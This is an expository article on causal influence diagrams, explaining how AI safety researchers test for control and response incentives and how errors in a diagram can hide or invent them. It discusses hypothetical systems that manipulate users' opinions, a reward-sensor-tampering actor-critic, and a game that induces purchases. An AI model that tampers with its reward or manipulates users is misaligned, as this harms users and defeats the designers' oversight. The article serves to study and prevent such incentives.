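# How to build incentive diagrams for systems whose causal structure is unknown

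## What an incentive diagram shows

An incentive diagram, technically called a causal influence diagram, is a graph of a decision problem. Its nodes represent an agent's choice, the quantity the agent tries to maximise, and anything else that matters to the analysis. An arrow from one node to another means that the first directly affects the second. AI safety researchers use these graphs to work out which things a system could benefit from influencing, and which it would have to take into account, if it pursued its objective well.

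Influence diagrams were first used in decision analysis, to help people make hard choices. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses them to predict the behaviour of machine learning systems trained to optimise an objective. The analyst does not need to know how the system works inside. The analysis only assumes that the system is "smart enough" to do what helps it attain its goals (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020, *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*).

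Work on incentive diagrams often returns to two concerns, tampering and manipulation. Tampering means influencing the process that produces the reward instead of doing the task, as when a system alters its own reward function. Manipulation here means changing a person's opinions or preferences to get a higher score, though other definitions add that the influence must be intended, covert or harmful. The two look much alike in a diagram, because in both cases the path from the agent's action to its score passes through something the designers wanted it to leave alone.

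### A recommender that maximises clicks

The standard example, from Everitt and colleagues, is a five-node diagram of an algorithm that chooses which posts to show a user. Its designers want it to show posts that suit the user's interests, and they score it on clicks. They do not want it to use polarising content to make the user's clicks more predictable.

| Variable | Node type | Arrows into it come from |
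|---|---|---|
| Original user opinions | Chance | Nothing in the diagram |
| Model of user opinions | Chance | Original user opinions |
| Posts to show | Decision | Model of user opinions |
| Influenced user opinions | Chance | Original user opinions; posts to show |
| Clicks | Utility | Posts to show; influenced user opinions |

A decision node represents what the agent chooses, and a utility node represents what the analyst assumes the agent maximises. Every other node is a chance node, which the 2021 paper calls a structure node. The arrows may never form a cycle, so the user's opinions appear twice, once before the posts and once after.

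Arrows into a decision node are information links, which show what the agent observes before it chooses. This recommender observes a model of the user's opinions but not the opinions themselves.

So far the diagram is only a graph, which shows which variables affect which. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes this graph from a model, which also specifies how they do so. In the 2021 version, a model gives every node except the decision a structural function, a formula that computes the node's value from its direct causes and its own random input. For example, if we omit the original opinions for brevity, the influenced opinion $O$ is some function $f^O(D, \varepsilon^O)$ of the posts $D$ and a random term covering whatever the modeller left out. The agent supplies the decision's function, called the policy, which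 is the rule it uses to turn what it observes into a choice. An optimal policy maximizes expected utility.

### Changes the agent can adapt to

Causal models describe what happens when someone sets a variable from outside. The intervention $do(O = o)$ replaces the structural function for $O$ with the constant $o$ and leaves the other functions unchanged. If the model includes an agent, it also matters whether the intervention comes before or after the agent chooses its policy.

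*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives a small example in which a mouse stands on the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go only 75% of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so going right wins it 70% of the time. If that probability changes to 0.1, a mouse that knows about the change goes left and still gets the cheese 70% of the time. A mouse that fixed its policy beforehand keeps heading right, and its success rate drops to 30%.

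An intervention is pre-policy if the agent can adapt to it and post-policy if it cannot. With several agents, an intervention can be visible to some and hidden from others. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) gives a general treatment of this case.

A variable's mechanism is the rule by which it depends on its direct causes, and an agent's policy is the mechanism of its decision node. A mechanism edge is an arrow from one mechanism to another, showing that changing the first changes the second. For example, changing the odds on the cheese changes the mouse's policy. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) treats pre-policy interventions as changes to mechanisms and post-policy interventions as changes to ordinary variables.

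Learned systems usually stop revising their policies when training ends. Kenton and colleagues point out that most reinforcement learning agents would pursue a different policy only if they were retrained in a different environment. The trained policy may still react to what it observes, but it will not change when its actions start to have different effects.

### The instrumental control incentive

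The recommender has an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinions if its choice of posts affects clicks by way of those opinions. Posts also affect clicks directly, since some are more interesting than others, so the definition has to isolate one channel. In an explanatory post on the Alignment Forum, Everitt, Fox and colleagues do this by imagining that the agent has two copies of its decision. The first copy acts on the world only through a variable $X$ (here, the user's opinions), and the second acts through every other channel. If the first copy makes a difference to utility, there is an instrumental control incentive on $X$.

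In symbols, let $X_d$ be the value $X$ would take if the agent chose $d$. Let $\mathcal{U}_{X_d}$ be the total utility when $X$ has that value but the agent's actual decision stands everywhere else. There is an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$, there is some observation $pa^D$ and some alternative decision $d$ for which

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\mathcal{U}_{X_d} \mid pa^D] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\mathcal{U} \mid pa^D].$$

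Suppose, for example, that political posts always agitate the user and apolitical posts never do. An agitated user clicks on a political post with probability 0.6, and a calm user with probability 0.3. A calm user clicks on an apolitical post with probability 0.4. The best policy is to show the political post, which gets 0.6 expected clicks. If the user saw the political post but had the opinions they would have had after an apolitical one, expected clicks would fall to 0.3. The two sides of the formula differ, so there is an incentive on opinion. If posts had no effect on opinion, the best policy would be to show the apolitical post, which would get 0.4 expected clicks compared with 0.3 for the political one.

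The formula shows that the channel through $X$ affects the score, but not whether it raises or lowers it. The formula would still hold if the agitation reduced the recommender's clicks and the post's other merits more than made up for the loss.

A diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if and only if a directed path, one that follows the arrows, runs from the decision through $X$ to a utility node. The path may end at $X$ if $X$ is itself the utility node. In the recommender, clicks and influenced user opinions meet this condition, but original user opinions do not because no arrow leads to them from the posts.

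That last result separates this instrumental incentive, which covers only variables the agent can influence, from the older idea of value of control, which covers any variable the agent would benefit from setting if it could. The recommender might well benefit from choosing its users' original opinions. As Carey and colleagues remark, value of control also implies that a chess program always has an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, even if it has no way to do so.

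Instrumental control incentives also exclude side effects. If posts changed opinions but opinions didn't affect clicks, the recommender could transform its users' politics and the diagram would still show no instrumental control incentive on their opinions. The incentive needs both links, from posts to opinions and from opinions to clicks. Carey and colleagues saw little hope of removing the first link and proposed changing the objective to remove the second.

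### The response incentive and d-separation

An analyst may also want to know what the agent will react to. There is a response incentive on $X$ if every optimal policy responds to $X$. A policy responds to $X$ if some intervention setting $X$ to a value $x$ would change the decision for some values $\varepsilon$ of the random inputs, so that $D_x(\varepsilon) \neq D(\varepsilon)$. These interventions are post-policy, meaning that the policy stays fixed when $X$ is changed.

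Designers sometimes want a response incentive. A system should respond to its shutdown button, and the recommender should respond to its user's original interests. In other settings a response incentive is a warning sign, for instance when the variable is an applicant's race.

An arrow into the decision is not enough to create one, since an agent can observe something and have no use for it. The test therefore begins by deleting the information links that carry nothing useful, and the tool for finding those is d-separation. It is a way of telling from a graph alone whether learning one variable could say anything about another, given what is already known. It works by tracing paths between the two variables, ignoring the direction of the arrows, and checking each node along the way:

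- In a chain ($A \to B \to C$) or a fork ($A \leftarrow B \to C$), information flows from end to end unless $B$ is known. Knowing $B$ blocks the path.
- In a collider ($A \to B \leftarrow C$), it is the other way round. The path is blocked unless $B$, or something downstream of $B$, is known.

A single blocked node blocks the whole path. If every path between two variables is blocked, the known variables d-separate them, so the two variables are independent given the known ones.

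In the Alignment Forum post's example, Mr Jones wants green grass and must decide whether to run his lawn sprinkler. Before deciding, he sees the weather forecast and whether the newspaper has arrived. The weather affects the forecast and the grass, and the sprinkler affects the grass. The test for each observation is whether an open path connects it to the utility when the decision and the other observations are treated as known.

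The path forecast ← weather → grass forks at the weather, which Mr Jones does not know, so the path is open and the forecast is useful. Two paths connect the newspaper to the grass. The first, newspaper → sprinkler → grass, is blocked because it is a chain through a known node. The second, newspaper → sprinkler ← forecast ← weather → grass, is open at the sprinkler, which is a known collider, but blocked at the forecast, which is known and sits in a chain. The newspaper is therefore useless to him, and its information link can be removed.

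After this pruning, the diagram admits a response incentive on $X$ if and only if a directed path still leads from $X$ to the decision. Mr Jones has a response incentive on the forecast and on the weather, which he never observes but which influences his decision through the forecast. He has none on the newspaper, or on the groundwater level, which has no path to his decision.

In practice, the indirect causal path is often the one that matters. Everitt and colleagues describe a university that predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. In their hypothetical cohort, gender does not affect grades, so the link from gender to the prediction is removed. Race affects which school a student attends, and school quality affects grades. The diagram therefore admits a response incentive on race, even though race is not an input to the predictor.

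### What a path proves

Both tests are sound and complete. A test is sound if any incentive it rules out is absent from every model with that graph. It is complete if it rules out every incentive that the graph alone can rule out, so wherever it finds a path, at least one model with that graph has the incentive.

To prove soundness for the control incentive, suppose there is no path from the decision through $X$ to utility. Then either the decision cannot affect $X$, so $X_d$ equals $X$, or $X$ cannot affect utility, so its value makes no difference. In both cases the two sides of the formula are equal. To prove completeness, Carey and colleagues construct a model for any graph that has the path. Every variable is 0 or 1, each node on the path copies the one before it, and everything off the path is 0. The best decision is 1, which gives a utility of 1. Setting $X$ to the value it would have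 under decision 0 lowers utility to 0, so this model has the incentive.

A model constructed to contain an incentive is weak evidence about a real system. If a calm user in the invented example above also clicked on the political post with probability 0.6, the graph and its path would stay the same, but the incentive would disappear. In *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, Carey (2024) accepts that the tests can be definitive in only one direction. He writes that it remains an open question how often an incentive is present when the graph permits it. The graph also doesn't show how strong the incentive would be.

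The negative result is the firm one, but it applies to optimal policies, and the proofs cover only diagrams with a single decision. That is enough for a classifier, or for treating the choice of a whole policy as one decision. Carey and colleagues caution that if two variables tend to move together, an incentive to control one can produce the same behaviour as an incentive to control the other, even though the test finds no incentive to control the other.

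### What the modeller must supply

To run either test, an analyst has to choose the variables, draw the arrows, and say which nodes are decisions and which are utilities. The analyst doesn't have to specify the structural functions or probabilities, which helps when, for example, they are confident that posts affect opinions but don't know by how much.

Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that, to draw the arrows in an incentive diagram, "the causal relationships between variables must be known." They reply that all causal models share this difficulty, and that it is milder here because the relationships often follow directly from design choices about the agent and its objective. Kenton and colleagues, however, write that in practice modellers often assume the diagram without much justification, and that mistakes in it can become mistakes in the safety analysis.

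The reply covers part of the recommender's diagram. The engineers decide what the system observes and that it is scored on clicks, so they can fill in the information link and the utility node without studying users. But the incentive to manipulate depends on whether the posts change what users think and whether that changes what they click, and the engineers would have to study users to find out.

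## Which errors in a diagram change its conclusions

Engineers building a recommender cannot study every possible link between posts, opinions and clicks, so it helps to know which mistakes in the diagram would matter. Some don't change the conclusions, others make the analyst worry about an incentive that doesn't exist, and a few make a dangerous system look safe.

### Missing and surplus edges

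The test for an instrumental control incentive on $X$ is whether the diagram has a directed path from the decision $D$ through $X$ to a utility node $U$. If the diagram contains every edge of the real system plus some surplus ones, it also contains every path in the real system. So if the diagram has no path from $D$ through $X$ to $U$, the real system has none either, and the analyst can conclude that there is no such incentive. However, a surplus edge can complete a path that the real system lacks, which produces a false positive.

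If the diagram instead lacks an edge, every path in it is still real, but the system may have a path that the diagram doesn't show. So a missing edge can lead the analyst to clear a system that could gain by tampering or manipulation, while a surplus edge can only raise a false alarm. An arrow drawn backwards is both a missing edge and a surplus edge, so it can cause either mistake.

Edges into the decision $D$ never affect the result of this test, because a path that starts at $D$ could use one only by returning to $D$, and the diagram cannot contain cycles. Engineers who are wrong about what their recommender observes will therefore still correctly determine whether the graph admits an incentive to change users' opinions.

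An analyst who is unsure about several arrows can draw them all and run the test once. If no path appears, no subset of them would produce one. But if the analyst draws every arrow that the order of events permits, the test flags every variable that comes between the decision and the utility, and clears only variables settled before the agent acted.

Peters and Bühlmann (2013), in *Structural Intervention Distance (SID) for Evaluating Causal Graphs*, prove a general result similar to this asymmetry, though none of the works cited here derives the asymmetry for incentive diagrams. They compare a true graph with an estimated one by checking, for each ordered pair of variables, whether the estimate correctly predicts how setting the first affects the second. All the predictions are correct, whatever the probabilities, exactly when the estimate contains every edge of the true graph. In their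 five-variable example, adding an edge causes no errors, while reversing one makes eight of the 20 predictions wrong.

Surplus edges are harmless in that setting because the analyst also has data, and with enough data the fitted model will show no direct effect along them. The incentive test uses only the graph, so it treats a surplus edge like any other.

Studies of related problems show the same pattern. *Active Learning for Optimal Intervention Design in Causal Models* (2022) tests algorithms that search for the intervention that brings a system closest to a target. Surplus edges in the graph made the algorithms perform only slightly worse, but missing and reversed edges caused errors that further experiments could not correct. In *Uncertainty-aware Causal Decision Making via Effect Bound Decomposition* (2026), surplus edges widened the estimated range for a causal effect, but it still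 contained the correct range. *Beyond Conditional Independence* (2026), which is about tracing faults to their root causes, proves that any explanation possible under a sparse graph remains possible when edges are added.

A missing edge can also be impossible to detect from records of the system's behaviour. In an appendix to *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues compare two diagrams, one with an arrow from $X$ to utility and one without. Both fit the same joint probabilities under every policy the agent might adopt, but only the diagram with the arrow shows the incentive. This could happen to the recommender if each kind of post always produced the same opinion. The records would then show which posts got clicks, but not whether the opinion affected the clicks.

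### Finding the edges that matter

Adding most missing edges would not change the conclusion. A simple rule, newly derived here from the path test, lists the single edges that would overturn a finding of "no incentive on $X$".

| What the diagram shows | Where a decisive missing edge starts | Where it ends |
|---|---|---|
| $D$ does not reach $X$, but $X$ reaches $U$ | $D$ or any of its descendants | $X$ or any of its ancestors |
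| $D$ reaches $X$, but $X$ does not reach $U$ | $X$ or any of its descendants | $U$ or any of its ancestors |
| Neither link exists | No single edge is enough | |

In the first two cases, one half of the path already exists, so a new edge is decisive if it completes the other half. To do that, it must start at a node that the missing half's first node can already reach and end at a node that already leads to the missing half's last node. In both cases, the analyst leaves out any edge that would create a cycle. If both halves are missing, completing the path takes at least two new edges, because in a graph without cycles the same edge cannot lie both before and after $X$.

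Carey and colleagues propose a redesigned recommender that is scored on predicted clicks instead of real ones. The prediction depends on the posts and on a model of the user's original opinions. Posts still influence opinions, but the influenced opinions no longer affect the score, so the diagram shows no incentive to change them. The second row of the table applies. The influenced opinions have no descendants in this diagram, so any edge that would change this conclusion has to start there. The finding therefore depends on the absence of an edge from influenced opinions to predicted clicks, since an edge to the posts, the model or the original opinions would create a cycle.

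The user's original opinions are a much safer case. They affect the posts through the model, so any edge that let the posts affect them would create a cycle, which the diagram can't contain. No missing edge between the variables in this diagram could therefore create an incentive to control them.

A more detailed diagram can have more decisive edges. Suppose the engineers add that influenced opinions affect the user's later browsing, and that a log of old clicks trains the click predictor that produces the score. There are now six possible decisive edges, because one can start at the influenced opinions or the later browsing and end at the log, the predictor or the predicted clicks. The edge from later browsing to the log would exist if someone refreshed the log with recent data.

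If each of the six has a 5% chance of existing in the real system, independently of the others, then the chance that at least one exists is

$$1 - 0.95^6 \approx 0.26.$$

If the six omitted arrows are independent, the clearance would be wrong about 26% of the time, even though the engineers were 95% sure that each one was absent. Without independence, the figure could be anywhere from 5%, if the arrows always occur together, to 30%, if no two ever do. "Wrong" here means that the real system has a path the diagram lacks, though the system may still not have the incentive.

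### Response incentives do not follow the same pattern

For response incentives, adding an edge can remove an incentive as well as create one. Consider an original example in which a system must say whether a machine is faulty, and scores 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Faulty and working machines are equally common. The system sees a sensor reading that is correct 90% of the time, and sensor noise accounts for the errors. The edges are:

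- true state → reading
- noise → reading
- reading → decision
- true state → score
- decision → score

The best policy is to follow the reading, which gives an expected score of 0.9. Setting the noise so that the sensor errs would change the system's answer, so the system has a response incentive on the noise.

Adding a link from the true state to the decision removes the response incentive on the noise. The best policy is then to report the true state, for a score of 1, and ignore the reading. In terms of d-separation, the path reading ← true state → score was open because the system did not observe the true state, and it closes once the system does. The reading becomes useless, so its information link is removed, and no path remains from the noise to the decision.

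The fitness-tracker diagram that Everitt and colleagues use in their 2019 paper has the same shape. A system recommends how many calories to eat, using a step count as a proxy for physical activity. The tracker's firmware affects the count's accuracy. If the system could observe physical activity directly, it would not need the step count and would have no reason to respond to a change in the firmware.

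If the analyst draws a surplus link from the true state to the decision, the diagram will hide a real response incentive on the noise. If the link exists and the analyst omits it, the diagram will show a response incentive that isn't there. Only adding an information link can remove an incentive this way, because it adds to what the agent knows, and knowing more can close a path. Adding any other edge leaves the agent's knowledge unchanged and can only open more paths. So information links can cause errors in both directions when testing for response incentives, even though they never matter for the control test.

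Omitting one of the agent's sources of information has worse consequences when designers want the agent to respond to a signal. Suppose an operator presses a stop button on seeing danger, and the score depends on the danger but not on the button. An agent that can learn about the danger only from the button has a reason to respond to it. If the agent also has its own perfect view of the danger, it learns nothing new from the button, and the response incentive on the button disappears. A diagram that omits that view would make the button look more reliable than it is.

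Engineers choose a system's inputs, but agents can find sources of information nobody planned for. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a poker player who sneaks a look at an opponent's cards.

Reversing an edge can also change a diagram's conclusions. In the appendix to *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues reverse the edge between two variables, and the diagram no longer shows that one of them can have a response incentive. Both versions again fit the same probabilities under any policy.

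### What a yes-or-no answer hides

Even with a correct graph, the control test can give the same result for systems that behave very differently. As an invented example, suppose a recommender is scored on a user's clicks both now and on a later visit. A neutral post earns 0.50 expected clicks now and 0.50 later. A provocative post earns 0.48 now, but with probability $e$ it changes the user's opinions in a way that raises expected later clicks from 0.50 to 0.70.

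The neutral post earns 1.00 in total. The provocative post earns

$$0.48 + 0.50 + 0.20e = 0.98 + 0.20e,$$

which is more than 1.00 only if $e$ is above 0.10.

| $e$ | Total clicks from the provocative post | Clicks gained by changing opinions | Instrumental control incentive on opinions? | Best post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 | 0 | No | Neutral |
| 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.01 | Yes | Neutral |
| 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.02 | Yes | Either |
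| 0.50 | 1.08 | 0.10 | Yes | Provocative |

The formal incentive exists for every $e$ above 0. At $e = 0.05$, the recommender does best by showing the neutral post. But if the user saw that post and had the opinions that the provocative post would have produced, expected clicks would rise from 1.00 to 1.01. By definition, that is an incentive on opinions, even though the best recommender does not try to change them.

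The threshold also depends on how long the effect counts towards the score. If the change in opinions lasted for $n$ later visits that all counted, the provocative post would score higher whenever $e$ was above $0.10/n$. With ten later visits, the threshold would be a 1% chance of changing the user's opinions. A designer could turn a harmless recommender into a manipulative one by lengthening the scoring period, without changing the path from posts through opinions to clicks.

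An alternative definition would distinguish the two cases. As Everitt and colleagues mention in their Alignment Forum post, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner ask whether the agent would act differently if its decision had no influence on the variable. In the click example, the recommender would not act differently when $e$ is 0.05, because it would show the neutral post anyway, but it would when $e$ is 0.50. However, this definition gives the same graphical condition, so an analyst who has only the graph cannot tell the two cases apart.

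A graph may permit an incentive that the system lacks. In response to this worry, Everitt and colleagues (2019) cite a theorem by Meek (1995), which implies that when a graph allows two variables to be dependent, they are dependent under almost all probability distributions. They think a similar result probably holds for incentives. The click example fits that expectation, since only $e = 0$ removes the incentive. But analysts often want to know whether an incentive affects what the agent does, and an incentive that almost always exists may still be too weak to do so.

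The test also doesn't distinguish between kinds of influence. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which is about agents that a human can override, points out that an honest agent and a manipulative one both affect the human's decision through what the human observes. Both satisfy the path criterion. A positive result on the human's beliefs could mean that the system will deceive people, or that it earns their approval by doing good work where they can see it.

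### Omitted variables and mislabelled nodes

In *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019) say that a directed path should generally run from one variable to another if and only if changing the first from outside could affect the second. An analyst can therefore leave out an intermediate step and draw an arrow directly from the variable before it to the variable after it. In their diagram of reward modelling, where an agent learns its reward function from human feedback, they omit the learned reward model and connect the feedback directly to the reward. They could not omit the human's preferences, because those preferences explain why separate pieces of feedback are correlated.

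Leaving out a common cause that the agent cannot affect is harmless for the control test, because no path from the decision goes through that cause, but it can change the result of the response test. The newspaper was useless to Mr Jones when he decided whether to water his lawn. But if storms delay the newspaper as well as wetting the grass, a late paper gives him information about the weather that the forecast may have missed.

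Sometimes a diagram omits the variable the analyst should be asking about. If the recommender's diagram had an arrow from posts to clicks but no node for influenced opinions, it could be perfectly accurate and still show nothing about manipulation. Merging variables can have the same effect. Everitt and colleagues describe one diagram in which a single node stands for the whole state of the environment, and another in which the reward function has its own node. In the first, the agent's action affects the state and the state affects the reward, just as when the agent does the task as intended. Only the second shows the separate path through the reward function that represents tampering.

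Merging variables can also cause false alarms. If posts affect a user's politics but clicks depend only on the user's hobbies, combining politics and hobbies into a single "opinions" node gives the diagram a path from posts to clicks that doesn't exist in the real system.

An analyst can also leave out something that the agent's score depends on. *A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (Vassend, 2026) requires a graph used for judging utility to include every shared effect of any two of its variables. For example, if orange juice and a medicine you are taking together cause a nasty side effect, how much you value the juice depends on the medicine, and a graph without the side effect would miss this. The equivalent mistake in an incentive diagram would be to omit an outcome that two variables jointly affect and that the agent is scored on. The diagram would then lack every path through that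 outcome.

Labelling a node wrongly can matter as much as getting an arrow wrong. In the control test, an extra or missing utility label has the same kind of effect as an extra or missing arrow. If the analyst marks too many nodes as utilities, the test may show incentives that don't exist. If the analyst marks something the agent also maximises as a chance node, the test may miss an incentive.

A mislabelled decision can be harder to spot. In an actor-critic system, an actor chooses actions using scores from a critic, which is trained to predict the reward. Kenton and colleagues discuss a diagram, from an objection by Paul Christiano, that does not model the actor as an agent. In that diagram, neither the state of the environment nor the reward lies on the path from the critic's decision to its utility, so the single-agent test shows no incentive on either. Kenton and colleagues say this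 is wrong, because the system as a whole is trying to influence both. A correct detailed diagram has two agents, so the single-agent test does not apply to it. A coarser diagram that treats the whole system as one agent is also correct, and shows an incentive on both the state and the reward.

Their general condition is that an analyst can trust this kind of graphical reading only when the decision is the one node whose mechanism adapts to changes in other mechanisms. A diagram that treats the actor as a chance node breaks this condition, because the actor's rule for choosing actions changes when the critic's rule for scoring them changes.

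## Diagrams drawn from a system's design, and disputes over them

Everitt and colleagues expected engineers to be able to determine many of the arrows in an incentive diagram from the design of the agent and its objective. Researchers have done this for several kinds of system, but others have sometimes interpreted the same designs differently. Several of these disagreements concern learned components. A design may include a click predictor or a critic without specifying what data it learns from, and that data can change what the system has an incentive to do.

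### A recommender scored on predicted clicks

The recommender redesigned to maximise predicted clicks has these arrows in its diagram:

- original opinions → model of original opinions
- original opinions → influenced opinions
- posts → influenced opinions
- model of original opinions → posts
- model of original opinions → predicted clicks
- posts → predicted clicks

Everitt and colleagues found that this recommender has no incentive to change opinions, provided that its predictor estimates whether the original user would click, without including the effect of earlier posts on that user's opinions. They suggested training the predictor to predict how many clicks each post would get if the site offered that post on its own.

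Kenton and colleagues replied that the diagram does not specify where the predictor comes from. Companies commonly fit such models to past user data. If they do, a change in how people react to posts would change the data, and therefore the predictor and what the recommender learns to show. A path then runs from the mechanism of influenced opinions, through the mechanism of predicted clicks, to the recommender's policy, and the ordinary diagram cannot show the arrows on this path.

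An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose each past user saw ten posts of one kind in a row. A political post agitated users for the rest of the session, and an apolitical post had no effect. As in the earlier example, a calm user clicks on a political post with probability 0.3 and on an apolitical post with probability 0.4, and an agitated user clicks on a political post with probability 0.6. A political session had one post at 0.3 and nine at 0.6, so the average click rate was

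$$\frac{0.3 + 9 \times 0.6}{10} = 0.57.$$

A predictor fitted to whole sessions rates political posts at 0.57 and apolitical ones at 0.4, so the recommender shows political posts. When the predictor is fitted only to the first post of each session, it rates political posts at 0.3, and the recommender shows apolitical ones. If political posts stopped agitating people, the whole-session rating for these posts would also fall to 0.3, and the recommender would switch to apolitical posts after retraining.

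| What the score is based on | Does changing this user's opinions affect the score? | Does the policy depend on how posts change opinions? |
|---|---|---|
| Real clicks | Yes | Yes |
| Predictor fitted to whole sessions | No | Yes |
| Predictor fitted to first posts | No | No |

The original finding is right about the individual user. Agitating a user does not raise the recommender's score, because the predictor ignores that user's new opinions. But if the predictor learned from whole sessions, the recommender still shows posts because they agitate people. Kenton and colleagues count this as influencing users in a goal-directed way. They think the 2021 paper was probably written with a different kind of predictor in mind, but the same diagram fits both kinds.

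### Separating opinions from everything else

Designers may be unable to predict the original user's clicks from the data they have. Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman, in *Counterfactual control incentives* (2021), illustrate this with a mobile game that chooses opponents for new players and tries to sell them expensive items. One tactic, for which they cite a patent, is to match a new player with a stronger one who carries an expensive weapon. The new player loses, attributes the loss to the weapon, and buys it.

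The remedy would score the system on what the player would have bought if they had kept their original ranking of the weapons. Everything else, including what the player had learned about how to play, would be as it was after the match.

The remedy works in one version of the story, where the opponent carries either a longsword or a flashier, more expensive sword that is no better. The player learns from either match that swords are useful. With the original ranking restored, the system predicts that the player will buy the cheaper sword in both cases, so it gains nothing by showing off the expensive one.

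Armstrong and Gorman then replace the flashy sword with an equally flashy mace. A player who watches a mace in use starts learning to use maces, so ranking and skill now change together.

| Situation | Player's ranking | Skill learned | Purchase | In the data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent has a longsword | Equal | Sword | Longsword | Yes |
| Opponent has a mace | Mace is better | Mace | Mace | Yes |
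| Opponent has a mace, original ranking restored | Equal | Mace | Unknown | No |

The system never observes a player who has learned to use the mace but still ranks the weapons equally, so its data fit both a model in which rankings drive purchases and one in which skills drive them. If the system learns the skill model, it will keep promoting the mace even if the original ranking is restored.

A few unusual players might fill the gap in the data. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who doesn't notice which weapon is stronger and buys the mace for its looks. But the system might then base its treatment of every player on this one artist.

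Koen Holtman, commenting on the post, thought its graph was drawn strangely. It shows the choice of opponent affecting purchases only through rankings and skills, but an opponent who stole all the player's possessions would also raise purchases, because the player would have to replace them. Holtman added the missing arrow and then applied the remedy to skills as well as rankings. This removes the incentive on both, but each further variable treated this way makes the system less able to maximise purchases.

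Holtman also gives an example in which the remedy helps. A recommender chooses five posts to show one after another, and the user leaves at the first one they don't click. Users click on a post about cats with probability 0.5. They click on a first post about pandas with probability only 0.4, but those who do become so keen on pandas that they click on every later panda post. The expected number of clicks is therefore 2.0 for five panda posts, compared with about 0.97 for five cat posts. A recommender that ignores its effect on opinions would calculate only about 0.66 expected clicks for the panda posts, so it would show cats.

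But Holtman doubts that a real recommender could have the accurate model of original opinions that the diagram assumes. Recommenders pool clicks from many users, which makes it hard to distinguish people's opinions before they saw a set of posts from their opinions afterwards. Learning from only one post per user would avoid the problem but waste much of the data, nine-tenths of it in the session example above.

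The researchers who drew the diagram replied that the incentive had never covered side effects, and that they had started calling it an "instrumental control incentive" to make this clearer. Armstrong answered that the danger went beyond side effects, because the system can learn to behave as if it were deliberately manipulating the player. The example of the whole-session predictor supports Armstrong's point, because the recommender that uses it chooses the same posts as one that manipulates users to get real clicks.

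### Path-specific objectives

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) sets out a more careful version of the remedy, which Kenton and colleagues cite as the likely intention behind the redesigned recommender. The method first divides the environment into ordinary and "delicate" parts. A delicate part, such as a person's political beliefs, is one that designers can't easily write a reward for and that deliberate action could easily harm.

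An ordinary agent picks the action $a$ with the highest expected utility, including whatever $a$ does to the delicate state $Z$. An agent with a path-specific objective gets credit only for effects that don't pass through $Z$. Its designers choose a default action $\bar{a}$ and score $a$ as if the delicate state had developed as it would under $\bar{a}$:

$$\text{ordinary: } \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{U}_{a,\,Z_a}] \qquad\qquad \text{path-specific: } \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{U}_{a,\,Z_{\bar{a}}}].$$

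If the default is an apolitical post, a political post earns 0.3 in the session example, because the calculation assumes a calm user.

Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to estimate $Z_{\bar{a}}$. Designers can simulate what would happen under a policy they trust, apply a rule for how the delicate state usually changes, or freeze that state at its current value. Farquhar and colleagues classify the redesigned recommender's model of original opinions as freezing.

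In one example of the method, an agent is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns a reward of 1. The short path would earn 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can barge them into the river. An ordinary agent does this and collects 10. If the designers treat the person's position as delicate and freeze it, the agent expects no reward from the short path and takes the long one. But if the person falls into the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short path, so it responds to the delicate state without using it as a means to an end.

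The method protects people only if the delicate state is also "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues say that stability is hard to prove. In their simulated recommender, even random recommendations shifted users' preferences somewhat. Over more than one step, experiments cannot determine the path-specific effect without further assumptions, so designers may need a simulator.

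The method also requires a correct causal graph, and Farquhar and colleagues list finding one among the obstacles. If designers froze users' opinions but forgot that posts also affect users' moods, the recommender could still gain by changing those moods.

Farquhar and colleagues describe their method as removing the incentive, but *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) classifies it as hiding the incentive. In that paper, removing an incentive to influence people could mean restricting the system to actions that don't affect people, or perhaps penalising influence heavily. Hiding it means training the system with an inaccurate causal model in which its outputs don't affect certain aspects of the user.

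The difference matters if anyone later optimises the real system. Suppose a company trains several recommenders with hidden incentives, tries them all on users, and keeps the one that gets the most real clicks. Changing users' opinions still raises real clicks, so the company may select a manipulative recommender even though none of the training runs rewarded manipulation. If the recommenders could not affect opinions, selecting for clicks would not carry this risk.

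Carroll and colleagues warn that the right nodes and arrows for a given training setup are often ambiguous. They add that the boundary between a person's preferences and beliefs may be unclear, even though a diagram might give each its own node. The mace example has a similar difficulty, because a player's skill with a weapon and opinion of it are hard to change separately.

### An actor and a critic

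Kenton and colleagues respond to Christiano's objection about actor-critic systems by examining one that acts for a single step. The critic outputs $Q$, a list of the rewards it predicts for each action. The actor chooses an action $A$, which affects the state $S$, which determines the reward $R$. The actor's utility is the critic's prediction for the chosen action, $Y = Q(A)$. The critic's utility is $W = -(R - Y)^2$, which is highest when its prediction matches the reward.

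Suppose that doing the task earns a reward of 1 and altering the reward sensor earns 5. An accurate critic rates the two actions at 1 and 5, so the actor alters the sensor. If the designers changed the environment so that the task earned 6, the critic would learn the new value and the actor would switch to the task. The two components together therefore pursue reward, although neither has a utility that favours high reward as such. The critic gets its maximum utility of 0 for an accurate rating, whichever action the actor takes, and the actor's utility is whatever rating the critic gives.

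| Diagram | Decision nodes | Utility nodes | Incentive on the state and reward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic as the only agent | $Q$ | $W$ | No |
| Critic and actor as two agents | $Q$ and $A$ | $W$ for the critic, $Y$ for the actor | The single-agent test does not apply |
| Whole system as one agent | $A$ | $R$ | Yes |

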